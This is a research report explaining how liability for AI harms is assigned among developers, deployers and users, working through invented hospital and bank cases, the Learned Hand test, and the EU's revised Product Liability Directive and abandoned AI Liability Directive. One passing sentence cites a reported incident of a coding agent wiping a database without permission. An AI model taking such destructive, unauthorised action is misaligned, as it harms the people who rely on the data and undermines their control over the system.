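# Basu Chandola on assigning legal liability for harms caused by AI systems

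## Chandola's question and the legal terms it rests on

Liability law settles who must pay when someone suffers harm. This is harder when an artificial intelligence (AI) system is involved, because the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it and the person who relied on its output may all have contributed to the harm. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a bank uses a scoring model and rejects a creditworthy borrower, a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible, since the software has no money and no standing in court. The European Union (EU) has tried to write special rules for such cases, and lawyers in India are debating whether their country needs its own.

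Basu Chandola is an Associate Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank. His ORF profile page, *Basu Chandola*, lists his field as digital economy governance, including AI, data governance, competition law and cybersecurity. He also worked on secondment for the G20 secretariat during India's presidency and for the secretariat of the India AI Impact Summit, where he helped with research, drafting and negotiations for the working group on human capital.

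Limited searches of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) site and the Indian press found no readable article on AI liability under Chandola's byline, though one may well exist. This report therefore attributes the arguments that follow to the people who demonstrably make them, some of whom are easy to confuse with him. ORF's page for the tag "liability" lists four entries, all from 2024 and all by other authors. Anulekha Nandi wrote *Artificial intelligence and personhood* and *The first international AI treaty*, which also appeared in Marathi, and joined Samir Saran and Sameer Patil in writing *'Moving Horizons'*, a special report on regulating AI according to risk. Telecom Live's *Establishing predictable AI liability in India* is a one-paragraph summary of an article that proposes extending India's existing laws to cover AI harms and grading liability along the chain of companies involved.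 The summary names no author, and nothing in it connects the article with Chandola.

### A missed tumour

An invented case illustrates the legal terms. A hospital in India buys a diagnostic model, software that marks possible cancers on chest scans. A radiologist there reads a patient's scan alongside the model's output. The model has marked nothing, so the radiologist relies on it and reports the scan as clear. In fact the scan shows a tumour. Doctors find it some months later, when it takes longer to treat, and the patient loses ₹20 lakh (₹2 million) in extra medical bills and missed wages.

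Even if everyone accepts the figure and agrees that a correct reading would have spared the patient the loss, the patient does not know why the model marked nothing. The developer may have trained it on too few scans of this type. The hospital may have connected it to an old scanner that the developer had warned against. The tumour may also have been obvious enough that a careful radiologist would have seen it whatever the software did. More than one of these could be true. Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, a law-firm article from September 2025, discusses a very similar case, in which a wrong AI diagnosis harms a patient, and finds that India's existing regulation offers "only fragmented coverage" of AI harms.

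There are three parties between the model and the patient. The developer is the person or company that builds an AI system or has it built. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use in its own activities, here the hospital. The user is the individual who operates the system or relies on its output, here the radiologist. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and three co-authors draw the same distinction in a working paper on consumer law. According to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026), they find that responsibility among the three is "fragmented and overlapping".

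The patient is none of the three. This is common with medical, banking and hiring systems, where the injured person never touches the software and may not know it exists. With a chatbot, the person who types the question is often both the user and the one harmed by a bad answer.

EU law uses "provider" or "manufacturer" for what this report calls the developer. The EU's 2022 proposal on AI liability used "user" for what this report calls the deployer, so the hospital would have been the user under that proposal. The roles can also overlap. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both developer and deployer, and a hospital that retrains a bought model on its own scans has taken over some of the developer's work.

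### What a claimant must prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Tort law matters to the patient, who may have a contract with the hospital but has almost certainly never signed one with the developer, because it allows claims between people who have no contract with each other. The standard authority is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that she alleged contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumer of its product. Kachwaha also discusses the case in a commentary for Law.asia on AI liability in India.

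Most tort claims of this sort depend on fault, meaning that the defendant pays only if they failed to take the care the law required. The main form of fault-based liability is negligence. Guru Legal, a small Indian legal site, gives its usual four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a real loss. To decide causation, a court normally begins by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. The patient carries the burden of proof and loses on any disputed fact they cannot prove. In civil cases, proving a fact means showing that it is more likely true than not.

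Disputes over negligence are usually about breach. According to Lawfare, a US legal publication, American courts would judge an AI developer's care by looking at precedent and expert scientific opinion. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, courts will often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They will generally also count a departure from industry safety standards heavily against the developer. A negligence claim therefore becomes easier as a field acquires written standards. In a young field with few of them, the claimant has to argue from first principles about what a careful developer would have done.

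Lawfare notes that under strict liability, developers may have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took all due care. The common law has long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals, and Kachwaha points to a related rule in India, the no-fault compensation that victims of road accidents can claim. A claimant under strict liability must still prove harm and show that the defendant's animal, activity or product caused it.

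Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. Law School Policy Review's *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists what a claimant must show: a product, a defect in it, harm, and a link between the defect and the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the relevant statute requires. Product liability is often strict, because the court examines the product rather than the conduct of the people who made it. It is narrower than strict liability in general because it requires a defect, so the maker of a sound kitchen knife is not liable under it when the knife cuts someone.

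Under product liability, the patient has to show that the model was less safe than the law demands, rather than prove that the developer made a careless decision, as negligence would require. But the patient also faces a question that negligence does not raise, which is whether software is a "product" at all, and legal systems have answered it differently. A claim about a defective model also does not cover a radiologist who read the scan carelessly.

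Legislators can also keep the elements of a claim but change who has to prove them. A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. If the law presumed that a careless developer's failure had caused the model's error, the patient would no longer need to explain the error, and the developer would have to show that something else caused it. The EU's abandoned 2022 proposal worked roughly this way.

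### Why AI makes proof hard

These rules apply to AI, although none was written with it in mind. Guru Legal overstates the matter when it writes of a "regulatory void" around algorithmic decisions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on how English law treats new technology, has considered harm by AI under the private law of England and Wales. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so an AI system cannot itself be responsible for harm, and finds that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use in a range of contexts. The patient therefore has possible defendants and recognised claims, but the claims are hard to prove. Bharti and Kaur (2026), in *Enterprise Liability and Risk Governance in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*,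 attribute this difficulty to the assumptions of traditional tort law, which developed around human actors and clear causal links. They argue that those assumptions weaken when the harm comes from systems that learn, adapt and run with little human oversight.

The best-known difficulty is opacity. A diagnostic model consists of a very large set of numbers, which training has adjusted until the model's outputs match the labels on example scans. No programmer wrote code telling it to ignore a shadow of a certain shape. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, observes that such systems can produce outputs that nobody explicitly programmed, which makes it hard to trace damage to any one behaviour. Victims then find their claims difficult or too costly to prove. Botero Arcila thinks producers and deployers suffer too, because they cannot tell in advance what they will be liable for.

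Opacity has several sources, and a court can do more about some than others. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article that Botero Arcila cites, distinguishes the secrecy that companies choose, the ignorance of people without technical training, and the obscurity that comes with the scale of the models. A judge can order a developer to hand over its test records, and an expert can explain them to the court. But neither step will reveal why the model missed the tumour if the people who built it do not know.

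Even when opacity can be overcome, doing so costs money. Kachwaha, summarising the EU's reasons for its 2022 proposal, mentions that expert evidence may not be readily available, that requests for the other side's documents run into claims of confidentiality, and that the expense of suing can be disproportionate. If a technical audit of the model cost ₹15 lakh, it would use up three-quarters of the patient's ₹20 lakh claim before legal fees.

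Still, the problem of opacity can be overstated. A claimant in negligence or product liability does not strictly need to know what happened inside the model. It may be enough to show that the model performed worse than it should have, which an expert can test. If the hospital is still running the same version, the expert can run the patient's scan through it again, then run a thousand similar scans and count the errors. No one can recreate the conditions in which a tired radiologist misread a scan. But the expert needs access to the version of the model that made the mistake, and a developer that updates its software every few weeks may no longer have a copy by the time the patient finds a lawyer.

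Foreseeability is a separate problem, because a defendant in negligence is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Buiten and co-authors (2022) note that the errors of AI systems may be difficult to foresee. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the UKJT thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The taskforce thinks liability is unlikely where a bad actor misuses the system, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. These are expert opinions about what English courts would do, and the courts may decide otherwise.

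The scope of the exception for unforeseeable harm depends on how one describes the harm. Anybody could have predicted that a tumour detector would sometimes miss a tumour, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that a particular model would fail on a particular scan. English courts ask whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, and do not require that the defendant could foresee exactly how it would happen. On that reading, the exception protects the developer of a single-purpose medical tool less than the literature sometimes suggests, and gives more protection to the developer of a general system that customers use in ways its makers never imagined.

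Predictable errors make breach difficult to prove. Suppose the model misses 8 tumours in every 100, and radiologists working alone miss 12. The developer and the hospital both knew that the model would miss some tumours, but they could reply that it finds more than radiologists would. A patient whose tumour was missed cannot prove carelessness or a defect just by showing that the model missed it. The patient has to argue that the error rate should have been even lower, or that it was much higher for scans like theirs and somebody should have noticed.

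The number of people involved is a further difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* (2022) points to the many actors in the chain of events behind an AI failure, and *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, cites this and opacity as reasons claimants in India struggle to prove causation. Two situations tend to get confused. In the first, several parties failed and each failure was necessary to the harm. For example, the model and the radiologist both missed a tumour, and either could have prevented the loss. Courts have long dealt with such cases and can hold both responsible. In the second, somebody failed but the patient cannot tell who. Each defendant blames another, and a patient who can prove only that one of three parties was probably at fault may lose against all three.

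The division of control makes this worse. Buiten and co-authors argue that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems shift control from users to producers. A radiologist who reads two hundred scans a day guided by the software's marks has less control over the result than one who reads every scan unaided, but is still the only person whose name is on the report.

When an AI system has more components, more parties could be at fault for a harm. In October 2026 the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, released a liability guide for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative, often with components from several vendors. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the guide is a discussion paper, open to industry comment, on how existing legal doctrines apply when such agents act independently and cause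 harm. The hospital could buy a system in which one vendor's agent fetches the scan, another's reads it and a third's drafts the report. If the first agent fetched last year's scan by mistake, the diagnostic model could read that scan correctly and the report would still be wrong. The patient, who sees only a report saying the lungs are clear, could not tell which agent made the error.

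## Developer, deployer or user: who should pay, and on what standard

A rule that names the defendant in advance would help a patient who cannot tell who made the mistake, but lawmakers need some basis for choosing that defendant. Shaik (2026), in *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, considers this problem in industry, where one company may build a machine, another install it, a third supply the AI and a fourth run it. Shaik would divide liability partly by control, meaning who could have prevented the harm, and partly by foreseeability. It also matters who can afford the compensation and who can insure against having to pay it.

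In the hospital case, the developer has the most control over how well the diagnostic model works. It picks the training scans, sets how suspicious a shadow must look before the software marks it, and decides when a version is ready to sell. The hospital can't change any of this, but it chooses the scanner, decides when to install updates, and sets how many scans a radiologist must read in a day. The radiologist controls only the final review of each image.

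Knowledge of the risk is more evenly spread between the developer and the hospital. The developer may know that the model misses 8 tumours in every 100 across all its customers. But if the training scans included few patients with lung scars from tuberculosis, the hospital may be the first to notice that the model misses 20 tumours in every 100 among such patients. This is a reason not to put all the liability on the developer. If the developer paid for every miss, the hospital would have little financial incentive to report the pattern or to replace an old scanner.

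Ability to pay depends more on a company's size than on its role. A large technology company can pay more than a hospital, and a hospital can usually pay more than a start-up. The radiologist can pay the least, although many doctors carry professional insurance.

Insurance works best for whoever can spread the losses over many scans. Suppose one scan in a thousand leads to a ₹20 lakh loss. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year can expect about 100 such losses and budget ₹20 crore (₹200 million). A developer that serves ten such hospitals should be able to predict its bill even more closely if the misses are independent. But unlike radiologists' lapses, they may not be, because a faulty update can reach all ten hospitals on the same night. The developer's insurer could then face hundreds of extra claims from one mistake.

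Whether the law holds the developer or the hospital liable matters less to the two of them than it may seem, because they have a contract. Slaughter and May note that a contract between the AI provider and its customer will often settle who carries the risk. A liable developer can raise its price, and a liable hospital can ask for a discount or an indemnity, though a small hospital may have to accept the developer's terms. The patient has no part in these negotiations. The hospital is the most convenient first defendant for the patient, even where the developer should bear the cost in the end, because the patient knows which hospital treated them and the hospital's lawyers have a copy of the contract.

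### The human who is supposed to check

The radiologist does badly on all four tests but is the easiest person to blame. Botero Arcila describes research finding that people often defer to the machine, and that adding a human to an automated system rarely combines the strengths of both. This challenges the common assumption that humans are better at complex, contextual analysis and AI systems at repetitive tasks, which is why hospitals keep a human in the process.

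Workload makes this worse. A radiologist who reads 200 scans in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If a careful unaided reading takes 10 minutes, the radiologist has time for only 48, so a hospital that schedules 200 has in effect decided that nobody will check most of the scans properly. A court that asks only whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour may well answer yes, and the radiologist is then blamed for not doing work the hospital left no time for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

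Users should still sometimes pay. A radiologist who had ten minutes and ignored an obvious tumour was careless whatever the software did, and so was one who dismissed the software's correct mark without looking at it. If the law protected users completely, they would have less reason to look at the scan at all. It would be fairer to judge each radiologist by what they could realistically have caught with the time and information that the hospital and the developer provided.

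In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026). The court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as Google's own expression, which makes the company closer to a newspaper, liable for what it prints, than to a phone company carrying other people's calls. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, since hospitals pay radiologists to check and nobody pays search engine users to do so. Still, a developer that sells its model as a way to save doctors' time has a weak defence if it later argues that a doctor should have spent more time checking the output.

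### A worked example of the negligence test

A liability rule must specify who pays and whether they pay for every harm or only for harm caused by carelessness. The best-known test of carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. English and Indian judges also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it, but they do not usually do the calculation.

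Suppose each scan carries a 0.1% chance that the model will cause a ₹20 lakh loss. The expected loss is ₹2,000 per scan. The developer could halve the risk by testing the model more thoroughly, at a cost of ₹300 per scan. The hospital could also halve it by paying a second radiologist ₹1,200 to read each scan. If each precaution halves whatever risk is left, the expected loss falls to ₹1,000 per scan with either one and ₹500 with both.

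| Precautions | Cost per scan | Expected loss per scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ₹0 | ₹2,000 | ₹2,000 |
| Developer testing | ₹300 | ₹1,000 | ₹1,300 |
| Second reading | ₹1,200 | ₹1,000 | ₹2,200 |
| Both | ₹1,500 | ₹500 | ₹2,000 |

The testing costs ₹300 and prevents ₹1,000 of expected loss, so a developer that skips it is negligent. The second reading costs ₹1,200 and prevents at most ₹1,000, or ₹500 if the developer has already done the testing. A hospital that skips it is therefore not negligent.

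Testing alone has the lowest total cost, ₹1,300 per scan, which includes an expected loss of ₹1,000. Under fault-based liability, patients bear that loss because everybody has taken the care the law required. In practice, one patient in 2,000 loses ₹20 lakh. Under strict liability, the developer bears the loss. It would choose the same precautions, since they also minimise its own costs, but would add about ₹1,000 to the price of every scan.

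The result of the test depends on the figures used. The ₹20 lakh covers medical bills and missed wages but not pain or a shorter life. If a court added ₹30 lakh for those, the loss would be ₹50 lakh, and a second reading after testing would prevent ₹1,250 of expected loss for ₹1,200. The hospital would then be negligent for skipping it, even though the model and the radiologists are the same. The court also has to learn that the extra testing was possible and what it would have achieved, and usually only the developer knows this.

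### The dispute over strict liability

This gap in knowledge is one of the better arguments for strict liability. Under a fault rule, a developer gains little by looking for safety measures that courts would not know about. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever it finds a measure that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no claimant could have proved that the measure existed.

Another argument, made in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), is that strict liability is fairer because it would shift the risk of AI from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from it. The worked example partly supports this, since strict liability moves the ₹1,000 loss off the injured patient. But the developer passes at least some of that loss on in its price, so hospitals and other patients also pay, as they would under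 compulsory insurance.

*Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, also argues that AI companies should be liable for their products, as companies in other industries are, and that this is the best response to the cost of monitoring AI. It identifies corporate recklessness as the real danger. That is a good argument for liability but a weaker one for strict liability, because a reckless company is also negligent. Strict liability makes a difference only when the company was careful or its carelessness can't be proved.

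Liability rules affect how much people do an activity, as well as how carefully they do it. In the example, the developer takes the same care under both rules, but the hospital may use the model less under strict liability. If the model saves the hospital only ₹700 of staff time per scan, the extra ₹1,000 will lead the hospital to drop it. Supporters of strict liability would say this is right, because the model was causing more harm than it saved in costs.

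That conclusion leaves out how the hospital would respond. On the earlier figures, radiologists who work alone miss 12 tumours for every 8 that the model misses, so their expected loss is ₹1,500 per scan against the model's ₹1,000. Radiologists are liable only for fault, so patients bear the losses that careful radiologists cause. A hospital that drops the model saves ₹300 a scan, but its patients are worse off by ₹500 in expected harm, plus the compensation they would have received. Strict liability that applies only to AI can therefore push a hospital towards the more dangerous method. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the hospital strictly liable for every missed tumour, whether or not it uses the model. The hospital would then compare ₹1,500 with ₹1,000 and keep the model. But this would change the law for all of medicine, which few advocates of strict liability for AI are asking for.

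Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* argues that legal risk differs from mere danger, and that lawmakers cannot justify strict liability solely by calling an AI activity "high-risk". The example also supports this, since reading scans for cancer is dangerous work for a person too, and a good model makes it less so. Wu would keep fault as the general rule because it lets a court assess the conduct of everyone involved and deal with many kinds of claim. The weakness of this position is the cost, because a patient gains little from a close assessment of everyone's conduct if a technical audit would use up most of the claim. Wu's objection to the "high-risk" label also does not answer the argument from the developer's superior knowledge, which does not depend on the activity being unusually dangerous.

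How much strict liability would save the patient depends on its form. Under product liability, a well-tested model that finds more tumours than radiologists do may not count as defective, and the patient then bears the remaining ₹1,000 again, much as under negligence. According to the Indian working paper that ThePrint describes, defects and causal links are likely to be harder to test for in AI than in more traditional products. The paper cites research that treats hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, as a result of how developers design AI rather than as a malfunction. On that view, regulators may need to look at the design itself and not only at the harm it does. If every chatbot has the same flaw, a court cannot find one defective just by comparing it with its competitors.

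Strict liability is especially risky for small developers because they may not have the money to cover a year of unusually high losses. Suppose a start-up processes 20,000 scans a year at ₹1,500 each, earning ₹3 crore. With proper testing, it can expect 10 losses a year, costing ₹2 crore in total. Even if it raises its price to cover them, a year with 15 losses would cost another ₹1 crore, which it may not have. A large competitor faces the same average cost per scan, but that cost varies much less from year to year. Insurance would solve most of this problem if insurers were willing to cover a new product with a short record.

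The reply to exempting small developers is that their patients lose just as much when harmed. An exemption would make those patients bear the risks of a new business, and would encourage larger companies to sell their riskiest products through small subsidiaries. Strict liability, however, does little for a patient if the developer goes bankrupt. Compulsory insurance deals with both problems better than an exemption does, although it gives insurers some say over which start-ups can enter the market.

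Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, look for a scheme that protects the existing values of tort law without hindering innovation. They propose strict liability for personal injury and death, and a specially designed fault-based regime for injuries to dignity or reputation. There are good reasons to treat these harms differently. Bodily injury is usually more serious, and insurers have long experience of pricing it. Whether a statement wrongly damages someone's reputation depends much more on context, and strict liability for every false sentence could make it very hard to offer a chatbot.

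Their distinction between strict and fault-based liability is harder to apply to some of the incidents in ThePrint's report. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would come under strict liability. But a chatbot that misstates a refund policy and a coding agent that wipes a database without permission cause neither bodily injury nor damage to reputation. Nor does a bank's model that rejects a creditworthy borrower. One error can also come under both standards. If a model wrongly reports that a patient has tuberculosis and the result reaches the patient's employer, the side effects of unnecessary treatment would come under strict liability and the damage to the patient's reputation under fault. The proposal still fits the missed tumour well, because a delay that allows a cancer to grow is a physical injury, and the bills and missed wages follow from it.

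### Ordinary negligence, and AI as a legal person

In its 2026 legal statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examined how far existing English law can go without such reform. The statement covers unintended harm, including losses from a chatbot's mistake. According to Slaughter and May, negligence law often determines who is liable when no contract does, and its usual requirements will be easy to apply in many cases. In the hospital case, a court would ask whether the developer tested the model properly, whether the hospital set it up and supervised it with care, and whether the radiologist read the scan as a competent radiologist would.

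The statement is less reassuring about AI that acts with little human direction. Meghan Higgins of Pinsent Masons points to its discussion of how AI could create uncertainty in litigation. Liability typically falls on the person or company whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm, and an autonomous system makes it harder to identify who that is.

Slaughter and May count vicarious liability among the less straightforward issues. Under this rule, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, a hospital pays if a radiologist it employs carelessly misses a tumour. But an AI system is not a legal person in English law, so it cannot commit a tort for which the hospital would be vicariously liable. The patient must instead prove that the hospital, the developer or some other person was careless. A hospital that replaces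 a radiologist with software may therefore reduce its liability, even if the software makes the same mistakes.

One way to close this gap would be to make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Wu rejects the idea as a coherent basis for dealing with AI torts. It also has a practical flaw, because a diagnostic model, unlike a company, has no assets for a court to seize and no directors for it to order to act. A judgment against the model would be worthless unless somebody gave it money. If the law made the developer provide enough to cover the claims, the developer would be paying much as it would under strict liability. Otherwise, a developer could avoid paying claims by making its riskiest model a legal person with no assets.

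## The two EU directives and what became of them

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives that left liability with people and companies. It never took up the European Parliament's idea of legal status for robots. A directive is an EU law that sets a result and leaves each member state to write the rules that achieve it. In October 2024 the EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to software. The Commission gave up in 2025 on the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

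### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) was meant to make it easier for people like the hospital patient to prove their case. The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It proposed to change only the rules on evidence and keep each country's definitions of fault and damage.

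One change concerned access to records on "high-risk" AI systems, a category from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. The category includes many medical devices and the models that banks use to score borrowers. A claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible could ask a court to order the system's provider or user to disclose their records on it. The claimant could do this before suing anyone, which would help a patient who did not yet know whether the developer or the hospital had made the mistake. A claimant could also get records from a company they were not suing, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get them from the defendant.

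Courts could also order a company to preserve evidence, so a developer that replaces its model every few weeks would have had to keep the old version. Courts could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant still refused to comply, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

The "user" here is the deployer, which in the hospital case is the hospital, not the radiologist. The proposal took the word from the draft AI Act, where it was replaced by "deployer" in the final version. Under a separate rule, the proposal's presumption of causation would apply to people who used AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set.

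That presumption was the other main change. A fault claim over AI must link the defendant's fault to the system's output, and the output to the damage. The claimant still had to prove the fault and prove that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage. The court would presume the link between the fault and the output if that link was likely in the circumstances. Suppose the developer of the diagnostic model broke a legal duty by training it on poor data. The patient would have to prove that breach and show that the missing mark delayed treatment. The court would then presume that the poor data made the model miss the tumour. The developer could rebut this by retraining the model on good data and showing that it still missed the tumour. The presumption would not apply if the developer had only forgotten to register the model in an official database, because that could not plausibly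 change how the model reads a scan.

Further conditions depended on the system and the defendant. Only breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, counted against the provider of a high-risk system. A user's conduct counted if they ignored the instructions or fed in unsuitable data. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link, which gave companies a reason to keep good records and share them. For any other system, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

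The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof. In the 233 responses to its public consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commission deferred both strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review, on the grounds that AI products capable of endangering the public at large were not yet widely available.

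### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Its definition of "product" explicitly includes software, which settles whether software is a product in the EU. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if nobody else in the EU can be identified and it fails to name its own supplier within a month of being asked. "Manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, such as a bank that builds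 its own scoring model. It also includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that only uses a model it bought is therefore not liable under this directive, but one that retrains the model to look for a different disease could be.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable uses and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. They assess an ordinary product as of when it went on the market, but software that the developer continues to update as of when the developer gave up control, which may be years later. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient could not win just by pointing to a more accurate rival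 or to the developer's next version.

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but the directive lightens it. Once a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits similar to those in the abandoned proposal, and can require it in an easily understood form. This disclosure rule covers every kind of product, not only high-risk AI. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

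The broadest presumption applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. How much this helps claimants depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Irish courts already accept a fact that is more likely than not, so a claimant who shows that a defect is "likely" has nearly proved it. German courts normally require the judge to be fully convinced, so a claimant there gains much more.

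Manufacturers have several defences. Under the most debated one, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance of published research. It also covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating its model has to keep up with the science. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

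A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive takes most of this defence away from software developers. They remain liable for faulty updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as "after 9 December 2026", as the directive itself originally did. That wording left products first sold on 9 December under neither law, because the 1985 directive covers only products marketed before that day. The European Union corrected the directive in May 2026. A model that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules, although it may count as a new product if it is substantially modified.

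Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

### The missed tumour in an EU court

Suppose the hospital and the patient are in an EU country and the developer sells the model after the new rules take effect. The growth of the patient's cancer during the delay is a personal injury, so the patient can recover the extra medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

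Proving a defect is hard because even a good model misses some tumours, so a court is unlikely to call one more miss an obvious malfunction. The patient's best chance may be the developer's test records. If the developer withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If it hands them over, an expert may find that the model does much worse on patients who, like this one, have tuberculosis scars. That would be decent evidence that a defect is likely. If the model's complexity also makes full proof excessively difficult, the developer has to show that the model was safe enough or that something else caused the harm.

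The patient can also argue that the detector failed in its purpose. When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is a clear example. A tumour detector is a less clear one because it finds a disease that already exists, though it does so to prevent further harm. If a court accepts the comparison, every missed tumour counts towards a defect, even when the model finds more tumours than radiologists do. The court would still have to weigh this alongside the other circumstances.

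If the model is defective and the radiologist was also careless, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, because the directive does not let it pay less when a third party contributed to the damage. The developer can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. It cannot use a contract term to limit what it owes the patient.

The directive helps much less if the hospital made the mistake. If the hospital connected the model to an old scanner that the developer's instructions had warned against, the model may not be defective, and the patient has to sue the hospital for fault under national law. The AI Liability Directive seems, at first, to be what would have filled this gap. The patient could have asked for the hospital's records, and the court could have presumed that ignoring the instructions led to the missing mark.

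But the proposal might not have applied to this case. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, excluded cases where the AI only gave information or advice and a human assessment caused the damage. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human decision in the usual way. The radiologist read the scan and signed the report, so the hospital would have argued that the model only gave advice. The patient could have replied that a radiologist with two minutes per scan does not really make an assessment. The outcome would have been uncertain, and the exclusion would have affected many systems that keep a human in the process.

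### The refused loan

The second case involves no injury. A bank builds a model that scores loan applicants and automatically rejects anyone below 600. Someone who applies for a five-year loan of €20,000 scores 540, partly because the model gives low scores to people from certain postcodes, whatever their own record. Another lender agrees to the loan but charges six percentage points more in interest. If the applicant pays only interest until the end of the term, the refusal costs them €1,200 a year, or €6,000 in total.

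Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the model is a product and the bank is its manufacturer, but the applicant's claim still fails, however bad the model is. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, except where the property or data is for professional use. Financial loss is recoverable only if it results from one of these. According to the recitals, purely economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the refusal led to diagnosed depression, the applicant might claim the cost of treatment, but would first have to persuade a court that an unfair credit score makes a product unsafe. Even then, the extra €6,000 would not be recoverable, because it results from the refusal, not the depression.

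The AI Liability Directive covered any type of damage that national law compensates, rather than only listed types. The applicant could have asked a court to order the bank to disclose its records on the model. If these showed that the bank had never checked its training data for bias, in breach of the AI Act, the court could have presumed that this failure produced the low score. The exclusion for human decisions would not have applied, because the bank rejects people automatically. The bank could have tried to rebut the presumption by correcting the data and scoring the applicant again. It would have won if the new score still meant a refusal, as 590 would, but a score of 620 would have left it unable to rebut the presumption.

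Even so, the applicant might not have received the €6,000. The proposal created no new right to compensation, and countries treat financial loss differently. German law generally does not compensate purely financial loss that results from carelessness, unless the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant. French law does not generally distinguish purely financial loss from other kinds of harm, so the bank could have owed compensation in France but not in Germany for using the same model.

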